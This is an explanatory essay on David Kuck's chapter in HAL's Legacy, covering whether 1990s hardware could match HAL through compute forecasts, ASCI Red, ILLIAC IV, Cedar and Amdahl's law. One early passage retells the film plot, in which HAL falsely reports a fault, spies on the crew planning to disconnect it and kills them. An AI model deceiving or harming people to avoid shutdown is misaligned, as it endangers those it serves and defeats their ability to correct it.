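# David J. Kuck on supercomputer design and whether HAL could be built

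## The chapter, its author and the computer it tries to build

"Could We Build HAL? Supercomputer Design" is the third chapter of *HAL's Legacy*, a book of essays about HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. MIT Press published the book in time for January 12, 1997, HAL's birthday in the novel. The editor, David G. Stork, asked specialists in different branches of computing how close their fields had come to HAL. David J. Kuck, who had spent three decades working on supercomputers, the fastest general-purpose computers of their time, and on their software, wrote the chapter on hardware. He had to judge whether engineers of the 1990s could build a machine of HAL's size and power, and what design it would need.

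### HAL as a machine

Stanley Kubrick's film came out in the spring of 1968 and Arthur C. Clarke's novel a few months later. In the film, HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter with five astronauts aboard, three of them in hibernation. HAL tells a BBC interviewer that it is responsible for the entire operation of the ship. Garfinkel (1997) notes in the Wired article *Happy Birthday, HAL* that it could complete the mission alone if something happened to the crew. HAL also talks fluently with the two waking astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, beats Poole at chess, and recognises a colleague's face in one of Bowman's sketches.

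In the film, HAL reports a fault in the AE-35, a unit that keeps the ship in contact with Earth, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a soundproof pod to discuss disconnecting the computer, and HAL reads their lips through the window. It then kills Poole and the three hibernating crew members and locks Bowman out. Bowman forces his way back in through an emergency airlock and takes HAL apart.

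That last scene gives the film's best view of the hardware. Hubbard (1997), in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, described HAL as a room-sized central processor deep in the ship, with eyes, ears and mouth spread through the rest of it, on the pattern of 1960s computers. Bowman enters that room and pulls out semi-transparent blocks. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2001), in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, identified them as holographic memory, which stores data as patterns of light inside a solid, and noted that such memory had not yet left the laboratory. HAL loses its higher functions one by one as the blocks come out, and near the end it is still singing "Daisy, Daisy", a song that John Kelly of Bell Labs had programmed a real computer to sing in 1961. An engineer would see a machine made of many separable modules, in which each loss weakens the whole without halting it.

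Clarke's novel also describes the technology that led to HAL, in a passage that Dr. Dobb's quoted. It runs from vacuum tubes in the 1940s, through solid-state electronics in the 1960s, to a way of generating neural networks automatically in the 1980s, so that engineers could grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. (A neural network is a web of simple units whose connections change with experience.) HAL's name comes from "heuristic", meaning a rule of thumb, and "algorithmic", meaning by exact procedure. Clarke always denied that he had made it by moving each letter of IBM back one place. Neither the novel's grown brain nor the film's room full of blocks is a blueprint, so a designer in the 1990s who wanted to build HAL had to start from what the machine does.

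The film and the novel also disagree about HAL's age. In the film, HAL became operational in Urbana, Illinois, on January 12, 1992, and in the novel on the same day of 1997. In *HAL Origins*, an online reprint of parts of the book, Stork used the difference to show what a technical reading can add to a literary one. A critic might suppose that Kubrick gave HAL a longer life to make its death more moving. An engineer sees that nobody would take a nine-year-old computer on the most demanding voyage in history, and that HAL's software could be moved to a 1997 machine in a few days. That reading favors the novel's date, which the book adopted.

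Clarke chose Urbana to honour George McVittie, who had taught him applied mathematics at King's College and later took a post at the University of Illinois. The town also suited HAL because the university had switched on ILLIAC I in 1952. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois*, this was the first automatic electronic digital computer owned by a university. In March 1997 the campus celebrated HAL's birthday with a week of events called Cyberfest, including a screening of the film and a live interview with Clarke over the web.

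### Stork's book and its method

Stork was chief scientist at the Ricoh California Research Center and built computer systems that read lips, an interest he traced to the scene in the pod. *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1997), the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford that January, lists the questions behind the book: where the filmmakers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic, what trends they had missed, and whether anyone could build a HAL. The exercise makes sense only if the film's details mean something. Stork argued that they do because Kubrick and Clarke had consulted scientists in universities, in industry and at NASA, and had departed from the science only rarely and on purpose.

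The chapter on chess shows the method at its best. Murray Campbell, one of the builders of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, traced HAL's game against Poole to a real one between two undistinguished players in Hamburg in 1913. He noticed that HAL makes one move that is probably not the best available but sets a trap. Deep Blue would not do this, because chess programs of its kind assume that the opponent always finds the best reply. Campbell concluded that HAL plays in the human style and has some idea of how good Poole is. Kuck had less evidence to work with, because a viewer can replay the chess game but cannot time HAL's processors or count its circuits from what is on the screen.

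Kuck's chapter is on pages 33 to 52 of the paperback edition of *HAL's Legacy* (Stork, 1998). It comes after an interview with Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence who advised Kubrick on the set, and before a chapter by Ravishankar Iyer on fault tolerance, which means keeping a computer working when parts of it fail. Later chapters deal with speech, language, common sense, vision, lipreading, emotion and planning, so the book moves roughly from the machine to the mind.

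The last chapter, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, discusses HAL's killings. MIT Press has since republished it online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*. In Stork's summary, Dennett argues that moral blame requires higher-order intentionality, roughly the capacity to have beliefs and wishes about beliefs and wishes, and that HAL has it. Kuck writes about feasibility. His abstract and the accounts of his chapter by Stork and the reviewers do not mention the killings or danger from machines, so there are no grounds for attributing a view on either to him.

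### David Kuck

Kuck spent most of his career in the town where Clarke set HAL's construction. He studied electrical engineering at Michigan, took a doctorate at Northwestern in 1963, taught at MIT, and was a professor at Illinois from 1965 to 1993, according to the University of Illinois' *David J Kuck*. He arrived as the only software researcher on ILLIAC IV, an early supercomputer, according to *David J. Kuck*, the university's profile for a 2012 alumni award. In the 1980s he founded and led the university's Center for Supercomputing Research and Development, which built a machine called Cedar.

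In 1979 Kuck also founded Kuck and Associates to make compilers, which translate what a programmer writes into instructions for a particular machine. His compilers also rearranged the work so that several processors could share it. By the time *HAL's Legacy* appeared he had left the university but still owned the company, which he sold to Intel in 2000. He had made his name largely in software, and when he wrote the hardware chapter he had a commercial interest in the success of machines with many processors.

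Kuck had won the Eckert-Mauchly Award, a prize for computer architecture, in 1993 for his impact on supercomputing, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *David Kuck*. He had also written a technical book, *High Performance Computing*. Richard Kenway of Edinburgh University reviewed it in Times Higher Education's *The parallel universe in need of an invisible hand* (1997) and did not find it optimistic.

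### What the chapter asks

MIT Press put part of *HAL's Legacy* on the web before publication, alternating complete chapters with abstracts, as Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind is Going* (1996) reported. Kuck's chapter was one of those that appeared as an abstract, which *HAL Origins* reprints. After asking whether anyone could build a computer like HAL today, Kuck breaks the problem into four questions:

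1. For a given technology, what determines how powerful a computer can be?
2. What general design, or architecture, would suit a machine that has to control a spaceship and also discuss "personal psychology with the crew"?
3. What types of hardware component would go into it?
4. How would the hardware support the complex software that HAL's humanlike functions need?

A computer's power depends first on its processor, the part that carries out instructions. Each instruction is a small step, such as fetching two numbers, adding them or storing the result. A clock sets the pace. If it ticks 100 million times a second and the processor finishes one addition at each tick, the processor performs 100 million operations per second. Supercomputer designers usually count arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and call a machine that performs a trillion such operations per second a teraflop machine.

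There are two ways to raise the figure. Engineers can make each processor faster, or they can put many processors to work on one problem at the same time, which makes a parallel computer. For a parallel computer the upper limit is a simple product:

peak operations per second = number of processors × clock ticks per second × operations per tick

A thousand of these processors would reach 100 billion operations per second if each had useful work to do at every clock tick. That condition is hard to meet in practice, and Kuck spent most of his career working on the problem.

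Deep Blue was a parallel computer of the day. A January 1997 feature in The Daily Telegraph, now online as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2008), described it as 32 separate computers working in concert, with 220 purpose-built chess chips, able to examine up to 200 million positions a second. Chips that excel at chess are no help in a conversation, and HAL would have to do many different jobs, so its architecture is a real question. Steering a ship means reading instruments and always sending commands on time, while talking with a troubled astronaut means searching a large store of knowledge in an order that nobody can set in advance. A designer could give HAL special circuits for each job or make one general machine and leave the differences to software. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, leaned towards the general machine in his interview for the book. Pham, in *Dave, Stop, I'm Afraid*, quotes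 him on the "extremely clear trend" in the history of computing for software on general-purpose machines to replace special-purpose hardware.

Stork thought the film's clearest oversight was its treatment of software. He believed that Kubrick and Clarke, like nearly everyone in the 1960s, did not grasp that software can be changed endlessly and is separate from the machine it runs on. That is why the Discovery's pods have so many buttons, when one good screen would have been enough.

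Kuck next discusses the risks of forecasting in his abstract. He writes that, in hindsight, some predictions in the film and the novel were far too optimistic and others not nearly optimistic enough. He finds fifty years of computer engineering breathtaking in some respects and disappointing in others, and says some promising computers delivered too little to win many users. He then proposes to forecast from hardware, saying that two basic characteristics, both changing over time, make it possible to predict the size and capability of future systems.

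The best-known regularity of this kind is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, who observed that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. These components are mainly transistors, tiny electronic switches from which engineers build both processors and memory. Dr. Dobb's gave the interval as 18 months, and other writers of the time gave two years. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the count by about 100, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Popular accounts were also often imprecise about what doubles. Pham, for example, wrote of "computing speeds and densities", but the law concerns the number of components. More components bring more speed only if designers use them well, for instance by fitting more processors into the machine.

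### Reception

Reviewers mostly passed over the chapter. Wilson (1997), in *HAL's Legacy and Large-Scale Software Design*, a review for Dr. Dobb's Journal, called it "a rather dry examination of supercomputer architectures" by a "compiler maven", and reserved his praise for the chapters on chess and language. Wilson knew the subject, having written a textbook on parallel programming. Yee (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, liked the book and summed up this part as "Moore's law and hardware improvement". Hubbard, writing for language teachers, listed supercomputer design among the topics he would not discuss. Pham did not single the chapter out, but complained that a good part of the book "drones on" like a text for a first-year computing class.

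The journalist at The Daily Telegraph gave Kuck more room than any of the others, with three paragraphs and two direct quotations. Andrew Boyd of the University of Houston later quoted him in a radio essay, *Hal, the Computer*, but for a blunt remark about the failure of artificial intelligence rather than anything about hardware. Stork summarized the chapter in one sentence of his introduction, writing that, given the steady improvement Moore's law describes, "we could soon build a computer the size and power of HAL."

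## How large and fast HAL's hardware would have to be

Kuck's abstract breaks off before he names the two hardware characteristics he meant to base his forecast on. They are most likely the number of components on a chip and how fast those components switch, because together these limit how much work a chip can do per second, but this is a guess.

According to Stork's summary, Kuck concluded that engineers could "soon" build a machine to match HAL. Stork himself went further. Later in the introduction that *HAL Origins* reprints, he listed hardware and chess among the fields that had already "met, and surpassed" the vision of HAL, and he told Garfinkel that the hardware HAL needs "is available". Whether that hardware already existed or would exist soon depends on how fast computers were improving and how much computing HAL needs.

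### Forecasting by doubling

The arithmetic of such a forecast is short:

growth factor = 2^(years ÷ years per doubling)

If capacity doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of about 10 in five years (3.3 doublings) and about 10,000 in twenty years (13.3 doublings). Over the same twenty years, doubling every two years gives a factor of only about 1,000, and doubling every year gives about a million. All three rates had some support in the 1990s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) wrote that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s.

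Supercomputers improved faster than the chips inside them. In *Unmatched*, a history of the field, Barkai (2023), a physicist who worked in it for almost fifty years, found that the peak speed of the fastest machine had grown about a thousandfold every 12 years since the 1980s, doubling roughly every 14 months. Moore's law, at two years per doubling, accounts for a factor of only 64 in 12 years. Barkai attributed the remaining factor of about 15 to complexity, meaning better processor designs, more processors working together, and faster memory and connections between them. Anyone forecasting a machine of HAL's size therefore had to estimate both how fast each chip would be and how many chips engineers could combine.

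### The first teraflop machine

In *Ultracomputers* (1992), Gordon Bell, a leading American computer designer, made a similar forecast that was soon tested. He named a Japanese machine with a peak of 22 billion operations per second as the fastest of 1992. A teraflop was 45 times that speed. Traditional supercomputers delivered 500 to 1,000 operations per second per dollar, so one that reached a teraflop would have cost one to two billion dollars. Machines built from thousands of ordinary microprocessors were much cheaper, and Intel was offering one with a peak of 1.8 teraflops for $300 million, or 6,000 operations per second per dollar.

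Bell thought it would be foolish for the US government to buy one. He argued that if it waited three years, it could have a peak teraflop for $30 million, the usual price of a supercomputer. Elsewhere in the article he put the price at about $40 million, assuming 25,000 operations per second per dollar in 1995. The increase from 6,000 to 25,000 is a factor of four in three years, the same as doubling every 18 months.

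In September 1995 the Department of Energy announced a $55 million contract with Intel for such a machine, later known as ASCI Red, to simulate the ageing of nuclear weapons. Intel demonstrated it in Oregon on December 11, 1996, a month before HAL's birthday, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*. With three-quarters of its processors in place, it ran at 1.06 teraflops on Linpack, a standard test that involves solving a large system of linear equations. The previous record was 368 billion operations per second, according to Intel's *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996).

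The complete machine went into service in 1997 at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico. TOP500's *ASCI Red*, an entry in the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists 9,152 processors running at 200 million clock ticks per second. At one operation per tick, that gives 1.83 trillion operations per second, the peak speed listed in the entry. The machine reached 1.34 trillion on the Linpack benchmark, and many real programs fall much further below the peak. The contract price works out to about $30 million per peak teraflop. Bell was right about the price but expected delivery about a year too early.

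ASCI Red had nearly 600 billion bytes of memory and filled 84 cabinets on 1,600 square feet of floor, "enough to fill a moderate-sized home", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*. It weighed 44 tons and drew up to 850 kilowatts, as much as 4,250 desktop computers of the time, according to figures in Tech Monitor. The same report lists 300 tons of air-conditioning equipment. These are probably tons of cooling capacity, an American unit, rather than weight, since 300 tons of cooling removes about 1,050 kilowatts of heat, a little more than the computer gave off.

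If being HAL's size means being large enough for a man to walk into, engineers had already built such a computer when Kuck's chapter came out. Flying it to Jupiter would have been harder, because the ship would have had to generate those 850 kilowatts and shed them as heat in a vacuum.

### What "the power of HAL" could mean

Nobody in the film mentions how fast HAL is, so a designer has to infer it. One way is to list HAL's tasks and look up how much computing power each one needs. Moravec collected such figures in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He found that following a white line with a camera takes about 1 MIPS and following a road about 100. Picking out solid objects in a cluttered scene would take about 10,000, which he estimated from demonstrations that needed an hour or so at 10 MIPS. A speech recognizer from Carnegie Mellon University with a vocabulary of several thousand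 words ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits. Deep Blue's chess chips did work equivalent to 3 million MIPS, but HAL would not have to play that well to beat Frank Poole.

Without world-championship chess, this list adds up to little more than 10,000 MIPS, or less than 1 percent of ASCI Red if one instruction counts as one arithmetic operation. The total is misleadingly small because it leaves out open conversation, planning and judgement, which no program did well enough for anyone to count the instructions. Moravec acknowledged that his data ended at about 10,000 MIPS, and he turned to the human brain for the rest.

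He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job:

1. The retina handles about ten images per second, each with a million points, and detects edges and motion at every point.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
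4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. ASCI Red fell short in both speed and memory, as the table shows.

| | ASCI Red, 1997 | Brain, by Moravec's estimate | Shortfall | Time to close it at 18 months per doubling |
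|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.8 × 10^12 operations per second | 10^14 instructions per second | 55 times | 9 years |
| Memory | 6 × 10^11 bytes | 10^14 bytes | 170 times | 11 years |

The units in the first row match only roughly. ASCI Red's rating counts arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, while a MIPS figure counts all instructions, including those that move data or compare values. One decimal operation may need several instructions to fetch its numbers and store the result, but some processors can do several operations in a single instruction. The ratio could easily be off by a factor of a few in either direction, which would move the date by two or three years.

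Moravec estimated that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and he expected their successors to be more than powerful enough a decade later. He was right about the speed, since the first machine with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, ten times his figure for the brain, appeared in 2008, according to Barkai. By this measure, what Kuck said would happen "soon" took about ten years.

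Moravec did not expect anyone to use such a machine as a mind, since it would tie up tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. HAL is an exception because it is a single computer for a very expensive voyage, and the mission's planners could have paid supercomputer prices for it.

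### How far to trust the brain figure

The weakest step in Moravec's calculation is the last one, where he scaled from the retina to the brain by volume. By his own figures, the retina has about 100 million nerve cells and the brain has 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by the number of cells would give 10^12 instructions per second, and ASCI Red would already have been fast enough. Volume may still be the better guide, because much of the brain consists of long fibers connecting distant cells, and the work they do should count for something. But the choice changes the estimate by a factor of 100, and we can't tell from the retina alone which method is right.

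Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had 3 million MIPS of chess power, about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and played about as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion. This is consistent with his estimate if Kasparov can apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called that plausible but had no separate measurement of it, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

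He also assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what about a thousand nerve cells do as a group. His figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each cell, which he admitted is probably too few to simulate a real one. Engineers who tried to build HAL the way Clarke's novel describes, by growing an artificial brain cell by cell, would therefore need a faster machine.

Ray Kurzweil, who sold speech-recognition systems and wrote the chapter on speech in *HAL's Legacy*, also compared HAL with the brain. According to Pham, Kurzweil expected computing capability to double every 18 months and grow by a factor of 10 million in about two decades, enough to match the brain. But growth by a factor of 10 million requires a little over 23 doublings, which would take about 35 years at that rate.

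A 10-million-fold increase in capacity fits within two decades if capacity doubles about every nine months. Pham wrote that speeds and densities both double every 18 months. If a chip gets twice as many components and each one works twice as fast, its capacity quadruples in 18 months, and a factor of 10 million takes about 17 years. Kurzweil probably arrived at two decades this way, but the fastest machines improved more slowly. Their peak speed passed a teraflop in 1996 and a million teraflops in 2022, so a factor of one million took 26 years.

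Later work has not produced a precise figure for the brain either. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates how many signals cross the brain's synapses each second and compares this with the rate at which a computer can follow links in a large network of data. It counts signals rather than operations because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations. Multiplying 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second gives 18 trillion to 640 trillion signals per second.

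The best supercomputer in a November 2014 ranking reached 23 trillion, just above the bottom of that range. The top of the range is 35 times the bottom, even though the method leaves out all communication within nerve cells and counts one nerve signal as one step along a link. AI Impacts also expects communication to limit computers more as they grow, because the number of connections has to rise faster than the number of processors. A machine that does arithmetic fast enough for HAL could still move data too slowly.

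Errors of this size have only a modest effect on a forecast. At one doubling every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about five years, so a 35-fold uncertainty shifts the date by less than eight years and a hundredfold uncertainty shifts it by about ten. Kuck could reasonably expect a machine of HAL's power before long without knowing how fast it would have to be, provided the doubling continued and the machine's processors could work together.

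### The small machines the film missed

Kubrick and Clarke assumed, in Stork's words, that "bigger is better". In *HAL Origins*, he said one of their main oversights was not foreseeing that computers would become small enough to fit into pagers and doorknobs. The film has no personal computers, and Bowman and Poole take notes with pen and paper on clipboards. Computer networks hardly appear in it either.

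Small computers also changed how engineers built large ones. ASCI Red was the size of a house, but it used the Pentium Pro, the same chip that many office workstations used in 1996. Intel said this saved taxpayers money because ordinary customers had already paid for much of the chip's development.

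## Parallel computers and the difficulty of programming them

A computer as powerful as HAL would have to be parallel, because no single processor could be fast enough. Each of ASCI Red's processors performed at most 200 million operations per second, so it would take about half a million of them to reach Moravec's figure for the brain, 10^14 instructions per second. A single processor executing one instruction at a time would have to finish each in a hundred-trillionth of a second. Light travels three thousandths of a millimetre in that time, so a signal could not cross a chip, which is several thousand times as wide.

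Kuck had worked with this limit since the 1960s. *The ILLIAC IV computer* (Barnes, Brown and colleagues, 1968), a design paper he co-wrote, called the speed of signals a serious barrier to faster sequential machines. In *What Do Users of Parallel Systems Really Need?*, Kuck (1994) wrote that supercomputer clocks had hardly sped up for a decade. He expected the same of microprocessors and predicted a "performance crisis" by 2000 unless parallel machines became practical. He was several years early, since microprocessor clocks kept getting faster until about 2005.

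In his abstract, Kuck asks what architecture would suit HAL, but the abstract ends before he answers, and neither Stork nor the reviewers describe a design by him. The two machines he helped build, ILLIAC IV and Cedar, are the best guide to the choices he had in mind.

### ILLIAC IV

The University of Illinois designed ILLIAC IV for jobs such as weather models, which repeat one calculation on many numbers. The plan called for 256 processing elements in four arrays of 64. Each array had one control unit, which read and decoded an instruction and sent signals to all 64 elements. The elements then carried out the instruction together, each on its own data. This saved the cost of putting decoding circuits into every element. Each element could perform about 4 million instructions per second, so all 256 would perform about a billion.

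Each element could directly read only its own memory of 2,048 numbers. Wires connected each element to four others in its array, those one place and eight places away in either direction. Moving a number ten places took three steps (8 + 1 + 1), and the longest move took seven. According to Barnes and colleagues, programs rarely moved data more than two places.

Sending every processing element the same instruction is awkward when the data need different treatment. ILLIAC IV had an "enable" bit in each element, which switched the element on or off depending on a test of its own data. In a weather model, the elements holding ocean points could be switched off while the control unit sent the instructions for land, and then the two groups would swap. If both calculations take equally long, every element is idle half the time, and with ten such cases it is idle nine-tenths of the time. HAL has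 to steer, talk, watch and play chess at once, but the four control units could run at most four separate programs.

Daniel Slotnick, who led the project, did not claim that the machine was general-purpose. He thought that expert programmers, working by hand, would get the best out of it, according to *A Description of the ILLIAC IV* (1967). The same document gave a price of $7.6 million for one array, with delivery in 1969. According to *ILLIAC IV Supercomputer* (2023), a history in the newsletter The Chip Letter, that array had cost $31 million by 1972, and nobody built the other three. The first programs ran in 1973 and sometimes gave wrong answers. Engineers got the machine working properly in 1975, at about half the planned clock speed. Because it also had only a quarter of the planned elements, its peak was about an eighth of the planned billion operations per second.

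Slotnick said he was "bitterly disappointed, and very pleased". The project had eventually met its main objectives, and its switch to semiconductor memory helped make older kinds of memory obsolete. But it had cost too much, taken too long and attracted too few users.

### Amdahl's law

Even if ILLIAC IV had worked perfectly, it would have sped up only the parts of a program that many elements could share. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severe this limit is. If s is the share of the running time that only one processor can handle, and N is the number of processors, then

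speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 5 percent and N = 1,000, the speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20, and the parallel efficiency is 2 percent. Adding processors hardly helps, because the serial 5 percent alone takes a twentieth of the original time. The table gives the speed-up for 32 processors, 1,000, and the 9,152 in ASCI Red.

| Serial share | 32 processors | 1,000 processors | 9,152 processors |
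|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 24 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 500 | 900 |

Kuck thought that this law, long an argument against parallel computers, had become a reason to keep working on them. In the early days, about half of a typical program ran in parallel, and increasing that share slightly barely raised the speed. By the 1990s the share was often well above 90 percent. At that point, cutting the serial share from 10 to 5 percent raises the speed-up on 32 processors from 7.8 to 12.5. He also noted that the formula overestimates the speed-up by assuming that the parallel part keeps every processor busy, and underestimates it by assuming that the rest can use only one.

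W. Daniel Hillis was much more hopeful in *What Is Massively Parallel Computing, and Why Is It Important?* He was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which sold a computer with 65,536 small processors. He argued that the opportunity for parallel work grows with the amount of data, so twice as many processors can often handle twice as much data in the same time. If the parallel part of the program that is 5 percent serial becomes a hundred times as large and the serial part stays the same, the serial share falls to about 0.05 percent. The speed-up on 1,000 processors then rises from 20 to about 650.

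Running larger problems on larger computers works well for a weather forecaster, who can always use a finer grid. It helps HAL less, because Bowman's questions don't grow with the computer and he wants the answers just as quickly.

Kuck also objected that hard problems grow in scope as well as size. He gave the example of simulating an airplane in flight by joining three programs, which model the air around it, the bending of its structure and the flow through its engines. Each program has to become more complicated to account for the other two. A data layout that suits one program is also unlikely to suit the next, so more numbers have to travel between processors. These problems would also arise in HAL, which would combine far more programs.

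### Finding parallel work in ordinary programs

Few users could program the way Slotnick's experts did. Kuck published "Supercomputers for Ordinary Users" in 1972 and, in 1974, a paper that measured the parallelism in ordinary programs in Fortran, the main scientific programming language. His group then developed Parafrase, a compiler that rearranged programs written for one processor so they could run on many.

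Such a compiler looks mainly at loops, where a program repeats the same steps many times, and checks whether one pass needs a result from another. Four simple loops show what it can and cannot do:

1. Each pass adds two numbers from a list and stores the sum in its own place: A(i) = B(i) + C(i). No pass needs another's result, so a thousand processors can do a thousand passes at once.
2. Each pass also keeps an intermediate result in a variable T. If the passes ran together they would overwrite one another's T, so the compiler gives each pass its own copy.
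3. Each pass adds one number to a running total. Every pass needs the total before it, but if only the final total matters, processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. For 1,024 numbers this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,023 additions, though rounding may change the last digits.
4. Each pass stores a number in a place that it looks up in another list: A(K(i)) = B(i). If the same place appears twice in K, the order of the passes matters. The compiler usually cannot know this before the program runs, so it has to leave the loop serial.

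Scientific programs contain many loops of the first three kinds. A program that searches a store of knowledge during a conversation is more like the fourth, since what it reads next depends on what it has just found.

### Cedar

Cedar tested these ideas in hardware. Cybenko, Kuck and colleagues (1990) wrote in *Cedar Project*, a progress report to the Department of Energy, that the goal was to show that future supercomputers could be general-purpose and easy to use. The team bought four computers from Alliant, each with eight processors that shared a memory, and connected them to a larger memory that every processor could read. Each processor followed its own instructions, unlike the elements of ILLIAC IV.

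A request to the shared memory passed through two layers of switches. Each switch could connect any of its eight inputs to any of its eight outputs, so two layers gave 8 × 8 = 64 possible destinations. If two requests needed the same output, one waited in a queue. To shorten the processor's wait, Cedar's circuits could fetch a list of numbers in advance.

Using commercial machines spared the team most of ILLIAC IV's hardware delays, but the software was harder. In November 1990, almost six years after the start, 16 processors were working and the team was installing the other 16. The clocks in the four clusters had drifted apart, so programs on different clusters got different times, and correcting the clocks tied up the machine for long periods. The operating system was faulty and sometimes moved a program out of memory without ever bringing it back. Cedar's first compiler also missed much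 of the work that could be done in parallel. The team rearranged a set of test programs by hand to find what the compiler had missed, then built the methods into a second version, which also did well on programs outside the set.

Cedar's design made programming easier but was difficult to enlarge. Kuck found that in machines with a few tens of processors, reaching the shared memory took roughly ten times as long as reaching a processor's own small, fast memory. Machines with hundreds or thousands of processors usually gave each one a separate memory and passed messages between them. In those built in the early 1990s, reaching another processor's memory could take a thousand times as long as reaching its own. At that rate, a program runs at half speed if one operation in a thousand has to wait for a number from another processor's memory. Kuck did not know whether engineers could enlarge shared-memory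 machines without slowing them down, and a HAL-sized computer would have needed many thousands of processors.

### Deep Blue as a measured case

Campbell's chapter in *HAL's Legacy* gives figures for Deep Blue, a parallel computer that played chess, one of HAL's own tasks. Each of Deep Blue's roughly 220 chess chips could examine up to 2 million positions per second, for a combined peak of about 440 million. In the 1996 match against Kasparov, the machine averaged close to 100 million, according to *HAL Origins*. That is about 23 percent of the chips' combined peak and half the whole machine's stated top speed of 200 million.

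A chess search is hard to divide among chips because a good program uses the results of each line of play to rule out others. Campbell wrote that this cuts the search after five moves from trillions of positions to millions. But when many chips search at the same time, some start on lines that an earlier result would have ruled out, and others run out of work and wait. By Amdahl's law, a serial share of only 1.6 percent would produce the same loss on 220 chips.

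The lost efficiency matters for the quality of play. Campbell reported that in earlier programs, a fivefold increase in speed had added about 200 rating points, the difference between an expert and a master. If that still held at Deep Blue's level, perfect efficiency would have added nearly 200 points. Deep Blue fell short of it even with a single, precisely defined task, chips made for that task, and a team that had worked on it for years.

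### The greatest grand challenge

In the 1990s the US government was paying for "grand challenge" computations, such as simulations of the atmosphere. In *High Performance Computing* (1996), Kuck called making parallel computing practical the greatest grand challenge, since all the others depended on it. He proposed five tests of success, which he had also set out in his 1994 article:

1. The machine delivers good performance on a useful set of programs.
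2. Performance stays within a stated range as the programs, the data and the size of the problem change.
3. Programmers can easily write programs for it and move existing ones to it.
4. Programs run well on different numbers of processors, and engineers can build larger and smaller versions of the machine.
5. Engineers can rebuild the design in newer technology without one old part holding back the rest.

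In 1994 Kuck wrote that nobody had passed even the first two tests outside narrow classes of computation. Companies had built and sold dozens of parallel machines and then failed, and almost nobody had published figures on how well the machines ran. He wanted a public database of such figures so that designers could learn from earlier mistakes.

Richard Kenway, who ran Edinburgh's parallel computing centre, agreed about the database but thought Kuck had ignored economics. In his review for Times Higher Education, he pointed out that only a few hundred organisations could afford the most powerful machines and each model stayed competitive for two or three years. He argued that the market was so small that every part would have to be one manufacturers already mass-produced for something else. ASCI Red had just taken this approach by using office processors. Kenway's objection is good because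 a design can pass all five tests and still fail if nobody can afford to make it, although using cheap parts does not make a machine easier to program.

Kuck's caution is hard to reconcile with the HAL chapter if "the size and power of HAL" means power that HAL's programs could actually use. That would require passing at least the first two tests, and HAL's mixture of tasks would make the second especially hard to pass. If the phrase means peak speed, the two are consistent, since engineers could soon build hardware that programmers might not be able to use well. The second reading is more likely because Kuck's 1994 article lists mistaking peak speed for delivered speed as a common error in his field, and because the sentence about HAL's power is Stork's summary, which mentions only computer design and hardware. Gordon Bell later divided the problem in the same way, writing in *Supercomputers*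 (2015) that the main challenge had moved from designing hardware to writing programs that run on many computers at once.

### Why neural networks are easier

AI researchers later avoided much of this difficulty by using programs that worked from examples instead of hand-written rules. Hillis described an early case at the US Census Bureau, which had to sort 28 million written answers into 232 industries and 504 occupations. Programmers spent sixteen person-years writing rules for a conventional computer, which could handle about half of the forms. A second program, on a Thinking Machines computer, compared each answer with 100,000 that people had already classified. It took less than a twentieth of the programming effort and handled more of the forms. The comparisons were all alike, so thousands of processors could make them at the same time.

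Neural networks have the same advantage. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights and adds the results. Doing this for a whole layer and many inputs at once amounts to multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. No entry in the product depends on any other, so each processor can compute its own block of entries, and all of them can follow the same instructions with little idle time. Specialists can write one fast matrix program for everyone else to use, much as Kuck had hoped to hide parallelism inside compilers and libraries.

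Graphics processors do most of this work. Manufacturers first mass-produced them for video games, as Kenway's argument would suggest. *ILLIAC IV Supercomputer* calls ILLIAC IV their "spiritual ancestor" because both apply one instruction to many pieces of data.

Some of the work remains serial. A network has to finish one layer before it starts the next, and a language model that generates a reply word by word has to compute each word before the next. A HAL built this way could hold many conversations at once more easily than it could speed up a single answer.

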